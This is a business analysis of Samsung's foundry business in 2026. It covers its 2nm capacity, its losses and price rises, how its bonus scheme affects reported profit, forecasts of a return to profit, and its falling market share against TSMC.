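In 2026, Samsung could help mainly with chips that customers had ordered before the March reports. The largest known example is the Groq 3, which helps with answering users' questions but not with training models. Its die is more than 700 square millimetres, according to Asia Business Daily, so a wafer holds at most about 75. At 10,000 wafers a month and an assumed yield of 50%, Samsung would make around 375,000 working chips a month, enough for about 1,460 of Nvidia's 256-chip racks.

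In 2027 Samsung should produce more Groq chips and, from about the middle of the year, the first AI5 chips for Tesla. A company that first approached Samsung in March 2026 would at best be testing and approving prototypes by then. TSMC's additional 3nm capacity would also start to arrive that year, so most customers short of 3nm wafers would get more capacity from TSMC before they could get it from Samsung.

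Companies that turned to Samsung because of the shortage could receive chips in volume in 2028 at the earliest. Taylor might be close to its target by the end of that year if nothing goes wrong. Together with the 21,000 wafers a month in South Korea, that would give Samsung a 2nm capacity of about 71,000 wafers a month, plus whatever it adds to its Korean lines. TSMC would have about 260,000 if it grows as planned, so Samsung would still be only about a quarter of TSMC's size at 2nm. Tesla would also have first claim on much of Taylor's capacity.

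Samsung's capacity could still matter a great deal to an individual customer. Google's I/O dies or a server CPU for AMD might need only a few thousand wafers a month, which Samsung could supply if its yields are good enough. Samsung couldn't take over a main product line from Nvidia or Apple in 2028. Its next large addition with a reported date, the second Taylor fab, isn't due to start production until 2030.

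## Has the shortage made Samsung's foundry business profitable?

The shortage had probably not made Samsung's foundry business profitable by early December 2026. It had filled most of Samsung's advanced lines and allowed the company to raise prices. But brokers estimated that the foundry and System LSI, the unit that designs the Exynos, together lost about 1.5 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) in the third quarter. Samsung doesn't publish a separate profit or loss for the foundry, so outsiders can't tell exactly how close it is to making money.

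### How full does a foundry have to be?

Suppose, as an illustration, that a fab's fixed costs (depreciation, wages and maintenance) are $10,000 per wafer when the fab is full. At 80% utilisation they are $12,500 per wafer, and at 50% they are $20,000. Suppose also that materials and power add $4,000 per wafer, and that the foundry sells each wafer for $16,000.

| Utilisation | Fixed cost per wafer | Total cost per wafer | Profit at $16,000 | Profit after a 15% price rise |
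|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10,000 | $14,000 | $2,000 | $4,400 |
| 80% | $12,500 | $16,500 | −$500 | $1,900 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $24,000 | −$8,000 | −$5,600 |

This fab breaks even at about 83% utilisation, or 69% after the price rise. At the old price, raising utilisation from 50% to 80%, roughly what Samsung's foundry did between late 2024 and early 2026, removes most but not all of the loss per wafer.

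When the fab is half empty, an extra wafer costs only $4,000 to make, so any order above that price reduces the loss. That is a reason to sell cheaply, as Samsung reportedly did at 2nm, but low-priced contracts can outlast the slump. Han Jin-man, the head of the foundry, told employees in June that some customers it signed during the COVID-19 pandemic had low-priced contracts, while new customers were much more profitable, according to *Samsung's Han Jin-man Expects Foundry Turnaround by 2028, Vows to Recover Competitiveness* (Hong, 2026). A full line can therefore keep losing money until the old contracts end.

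The Taylor fab will also add fixed costs before it sells many wafers. If Samsung installs $10 billion of machines there and writes them off over five years, depreciation would be $2 billion a year, or about 700 billion won a quarter, however few wafers the fab makes. So the foundry's results could get worse in 2027 even if its Korean lines stay full.

### Who paid the higher prices?

Samsung raised prices for new orders in July 2026, two unnamed sources told Reuters. Customers in China and the United States paid 10% to 15% more for 4nm wafers than they had a month earlier, and customers in Taiwan paid 5% to 10% more. Prices rose by 10% to 15% at 5nm and by nearly 10% at 8nm. Samsung declined to comment.

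Kim Rok-ho, an analyst at Hana Securities, told Moon that the size of the price increase mattered less than Samsung's ability to charge more and "still get the order." For years, Samsung had needed low prices to win work. Lee Min-hee of BNK Investment & Securities, quoted in The Next Web's *Samsung hiked foundry prices up to 15%, with China paying the steepest*, said customers were moving to Samsung and Intel because TSMC was at full capacity and raising its own prices.

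The differences between countries support this explanation. Chinese customers, who accepted some of the steepest increases, have few other suppliers. Taiwanese companies may have faced smaller increases because they could more easily return to TSMC. In that case, Samsung's bargaining power comes mainly from its customers' lack of alternatives and would shrink if TSMC had spare capacity. Samsung's increases were much steeper than the 3% to 5% a year reported for TSMC, but Samsung probably started from lower prices.

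The price rises were too small to end the losses on their own. Samsung expected advanced processes to bring in more than half of its foundry revenue in 2026. A 12% price rise on half of TrendForce's estimate of second-quarter revenue would add about $200 million (around 280 billion won) each quarter, less than a fifth of the estimated third-quarter loss. Wafers also take about three months to process, so most orders placed at the July prices would have reached customers in October or later.

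### Samsung's results in 2026

Samsung's first-quarter results, reported on 30 April, beat analysts' forecasts because of demand for AI memory, according to *Samsung postQ snapshot* (Rupani, 2026). Foundry revenue, however, fell 5.8% from the previous quarter to slightly over $3.2 billion, according to TrendForce's *Strong AI Demand and Early Consumer Electronics Inventory Build* (2026). The usual seasonal drop in orders for phone chips largely offset early orders from some TV and PC makers.

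Samsung as a whole had second-quarter revenue of 171.5 trillion won, or $119 billion (Fortune, 2026), and an operating profit of about 89.4 trillion won (Samsung, *2Q 2026 Pre-Earnings Guidance*, 2026). Samsung said that foundry earnings, excluding "incentive-related provisions" (money set aside for staff bonuses), had "improved significantly," helped by American customers and HBM base dies. It didn't say whether earnings had improved with the bonuses included.

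In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung's operating profit reached 107.4 trillion won, of which the chip division earned 106.5 trillion. According to *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* (Baburajan, 2026), Samsung said the foundry's revenue and profitability had both improved because of base dies, higher sales of advanced chips and new orders. It expected foundry revenue to grow by a double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter, helped by new phone chips and 4nm AI processors.

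"Improved profitability" can mean a smaller loss, which is how the brokers saw it. *메모리 홀로 110조···삼성전자 107조 영업익의 그림자* (고, 2026), an article on the Korean business site Newsway, gives an estimated loss of 1.5 trillion won for the foundry and System LSI together. Brokers also put memory's profit at about 110 trillion won, but they made that estimate before the results came out, and the two numbers don't fit the division's actual profit. If memory earned 110 trillion, the rest of the division lost about 3.5 trillion, and if the rest lost 1.5 trillion, memory earned about 108 trillion.

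권 reported that memory accounted for 140.7 trillion won of the division's 147.1 trillion won in revenue. That leaves about 6.4 trillion won for everything else. A loss of 1.5 trillion won on that revenue would be a margin of about −23%, compared with 72% for the division as a whole.

It would also be a larger loss than the roughly 1 trillion won that TrendForce relayed for the third quarter of 2025. The estimates may come from different people using different methods, so the loss may not actually have grown. Still, it is odd that the estimated loss wasn't clearly smaller after a year in which production lines filled up and prices rose.

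The bonuses are one likely reason, and System LSI may be another. *삼성 파운드리·LSI 흑자전환 난망···경영진도 보수적으로 본다* (고, 2026) reports that System LSI's head, Park Yong-in, told employees in June that the unit would lose money in 2026 because demand had weakened, despite near-record revenue in the first quarter. Since the estimates combine the two units, a worse year at System LSI could hide an improvement at the foundry.

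### How memory profits can deepen the foundry's loss

In May 2026 Samsung and its unions agreed on a special bonus for the chip division, paid in company shares. The bonus depends on the whole division's results, so it rises with memory profits, but each business must count its own employees' bonuses as a labour cost.

*Samsung's Han Jin-man* (Kim, 2026), an article in Edaily, reports that the bonus pool is 10.5% of the division's performance. It says that if the division earned 340 trillion won, an average employee in the memory business would receive about 630 million won, and one in the foundry or System LSI about 180 million (around $125,000). If those two units had 20,000 employees between them, which is only an assumption, their bonuses would cost 3.6 trillion won a year, or 900 billion won a quarter, well over half of the estimated third-quarter loss.

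The foundry can therefore charge more for its wafers, fill more of its lines and still report a larger loss because the memory business did well that year. When an employee asked Han about this at a briefing on 12 June, he said he was aware of the problem, according to iNews24.

Customers wondering whether Samsung can make chips competitively can learn more from the result before the special bonus, since the bonus depends mostly on memory prices. The bonus is still a cost to Samsung's shareholders. Besides the bonus, Han blamed immature technology, low-margin contracts, a slow move away from phone chips, and a poor strategy for older processes.

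The foundry's result is even harder to interpret because Samsung doesn't disclose what its memory business pays the foundry for base dies. If the memory business paid 1.5 trillion won more each quarter, the foundry's estimated loss would disappear and Samsung's total profit would stay the same. Any future announcement of a foundry profit will be more convincing if most of the improvement came from outside customers.

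### When did people expect a profit?

Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) reported in March that Samsung's foundry had returned to profit in the last quarter of 2025. This conflicts with other reports that it was still losing money then, and with all the later forecasts below.

| Date of forecast in 2026 | Expected return to profit | Source |
|---|---|---|
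| Before June | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Earlier expectations, via Farooqui |
| 8 June | Third quarter of 2026 | Chosun, via TechNews |
| 12 June | 2027 before the special bonus; 2028 or 2029 after it | Han, via iNews24, Hong and Kim |
| 30 July | "Near future" | Samsung's earnings call |
| August | 2027 at the earliest | Lee Min-hee, via The Next Web |

The most optimistic forecast came on 8 June, when *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years* (Farooqui, 2026) reported that a profit was now likely in the third quarter, one quarter sooner than previously expected. TechNews traces the forecast to Chosun, which credited better 2nm yields and memory-related work. On 12 June, Han gave the most cautious forecast, telling his employees that even 2027 would be difficult.

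Accounts of Han's briefing differ, probably because reporters relied on people who had attended. According to iNews24, Han said a profit in 2027 was nearly certain under the old bonus system but that the special bonus would turn it into a loss. Hong quotes him as saying that a profit was likely in 2028. Kim adds that it could slip to around 2029, and that a profit in 2028 depended on the foundry continuing to win orders. Han had little reason to be gloomy in front of his staff, so his caution deserves more weight than the brokers' optimism. (He may have wanted to lower expectations after the bonus talks, though.)

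On the July earnings call, Samsung said a profit was possible in the near future but hard to date, according to iNews24. It cited fuller production lines, better yields and higher prices. This is consistent with Han's statement if Samsung excluded the special bonus, as it did when describing the second quarter. The July price rises could also have improved the outlook since his briefing. But "near future" could mean any time from late 2026 to 2028.

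By the end of October, the forecast of a third-quarter profit had apparently proved wrong. In June, analysts had expected the foundry and System LSI to lose 2 trillion to 3 trillion won in 2026, according to Hong. If they did lose 1.5 trillion won in the third quarter, that would be at least half of the expected annual loss, so the analysts probably underestimated the annual loss.

Samsung's foundry could plausibly make a profit in 2027 before the special bonus, since Samsung expects more demand than it can meet at 8nm and below. A profit after the bonus looks more likely in 2028 or later, especially since the Taylor plant will add costs in 2027. Tsai reports that Korean industry sources also think the 2028 target depends on Taylor running smoothly and on large new orders.

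### Why did Samsung's market share fall?

Samsung's share of the foundry market fell during the shortage. The table shows TrendForce's estimates, which measure revenue and not the number of wafers.

| Quarter | Samsung revenue | Samsung share | TSMC revenue | TSMC share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $3.18 billion | 6.8% | About $33 billion | 71% |
| Q4 2025 | Nearly $3.4 billion | 7.1% | $33.7 billion | 70.4% |
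| Q1 2026 | Just over $3.2 billion | 6.5% | $35.9 billion | 72% |
| Q2 2026 | $3.26 billion | 5.9% | $40.2 billion | 72.5% |

(Counterpoint Research gives Samsung 7% for the first quarter of 2026. The two firms may count revenue differently, so it's safer to compare figures from only one of them.)

In the second quarter, Samsung's foundry revenue grew by 1.8% while the combined revenue of the ten largest foundries grew by 11.5%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung would have needed about $3.6 billion in revenue to keep its market share. TSMC's revenue increased by $4.3 billion in those three months, more than Samsung's total foundry revenue.

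A foundry's finances can improve even as it loses market share to faster-growing competitors. It earns more from the same line when it replaces a low-priced contract with a higher-priced one, and better yields can raise profit without processing more wafers. But a foundry whose advanced lines are full can't increase its revenue much until it builds more of them, and TSMC was adding capacity much faster than Samsung.

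Samsung's plans could lower its share further. Han said the foundry would phase out its profitable production on 8-inch wafers, an older and smaller size, because the market had become too crowded. This would free people and money for newer processes but give up some revenue now.

Still, Samsung's foundry revenue grew too little to suggest a boom. TrendForce (2025) estimated it at $3.18 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 it had risen by only 2% or 3%, while TSMC's had risen by about 22%. Until the middle of 2026, the shortage had brought Samsung many talks and some future orders but very little additional revenue. The July price rises and the Groq chip, which entered full mass production in August, came too late to affect these figures.

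TrendForce hadn't published its ranking for the third quarter of 2026 by early December, though the previous year's didn't come out until 12 December. TSMC reported that its revenue grew by about 16% in that quarter, so Samsung would have needed similar growth to keep pace. TSMC's forecast for the fourth quarter implies growth of about another 13%. Samsung's promised "double-digit" growth could therefore mean either a small gain in share or another loss.

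Samsung could even lose second place to China's SMIC, whose revenue rose 20% in the second quarter to more than $3 billion, or 5.4% of the foundry market. If both companies had repeated their second-quarter growth in the third quarter, SMIC would have overtaken Samsung. That would be weak evidence about competition in AI processors, because much of SMIC's growth came from chips for PCs and other electronics.

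### Can Samsung afford to keep losing money?

Samsung can easily afford the foundry's losses while memory prices stay high. The estimated third-quarter loss for foundry and System LSI, 1.5 trillion won, equals what the memory business earned in little more than a day. In early 2025, the loss equalled two thirds of memory's profit.

Samsung can also afford to build fabs. S&P Global (2026) put its free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, at 91.0 trillion won for the second quarter. That would cover the entire $44 billion plan (about 63 trillion won) for the Taylor campus. Samsung planned to invest 76.8 trillion won in its chip division in 2026. Customers considering a chip for 2029 can be fairly confident that Samsung won't run out of money before then.

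But this also weakens the financial pressure to fix the foundry. In the third quarter, a rise of about 1% in memory prices would have increased Samsung's profit by as much as eliminating the whole estimated loss. Samsung would earn far more by assigning a cleanroom or a team of good engineers to memory, and it has already given a planned foundry line in Pyeongtaek to DRAM. The bonuses give engineers a similar reason to prefer memory. Han told staff in June that he had no plans to encourage transfers between businesses through internal job postings.

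The memory boom also hurts the foundry's phone-chip business, because expensive memory weakens demand for phones. Samsung's phone and network businesses lost 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter, partly because of memory costs.

Jun Young-hyun, who runs Samsung's chip division, was due to lead a strategy meeting on 18 June about making the foundry profitable sooner, according to 메트로신문's *삼성 파운드리, 흑자 로드맵 다시 짠다… 18일 전영현 주재 전략회의* (2026). Han told employees that management was ultimately responsible for the losses. Samsung also needs the foundry's base dies to sell HBM, which makes closing the foundry unattractive even if outside orders fall short.

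Samsung expects the memory shortage to continue in 2028, the year Han hopes the foundry will make a profit. Memory prices have fallen sharply after past booms. If they fall again before the foundry is profitable, Samsung will have to pay Taylor's costs out of much less revenue, and foundry losses that hardly mattered in 2026 could again take a large part of the chip division's profit.
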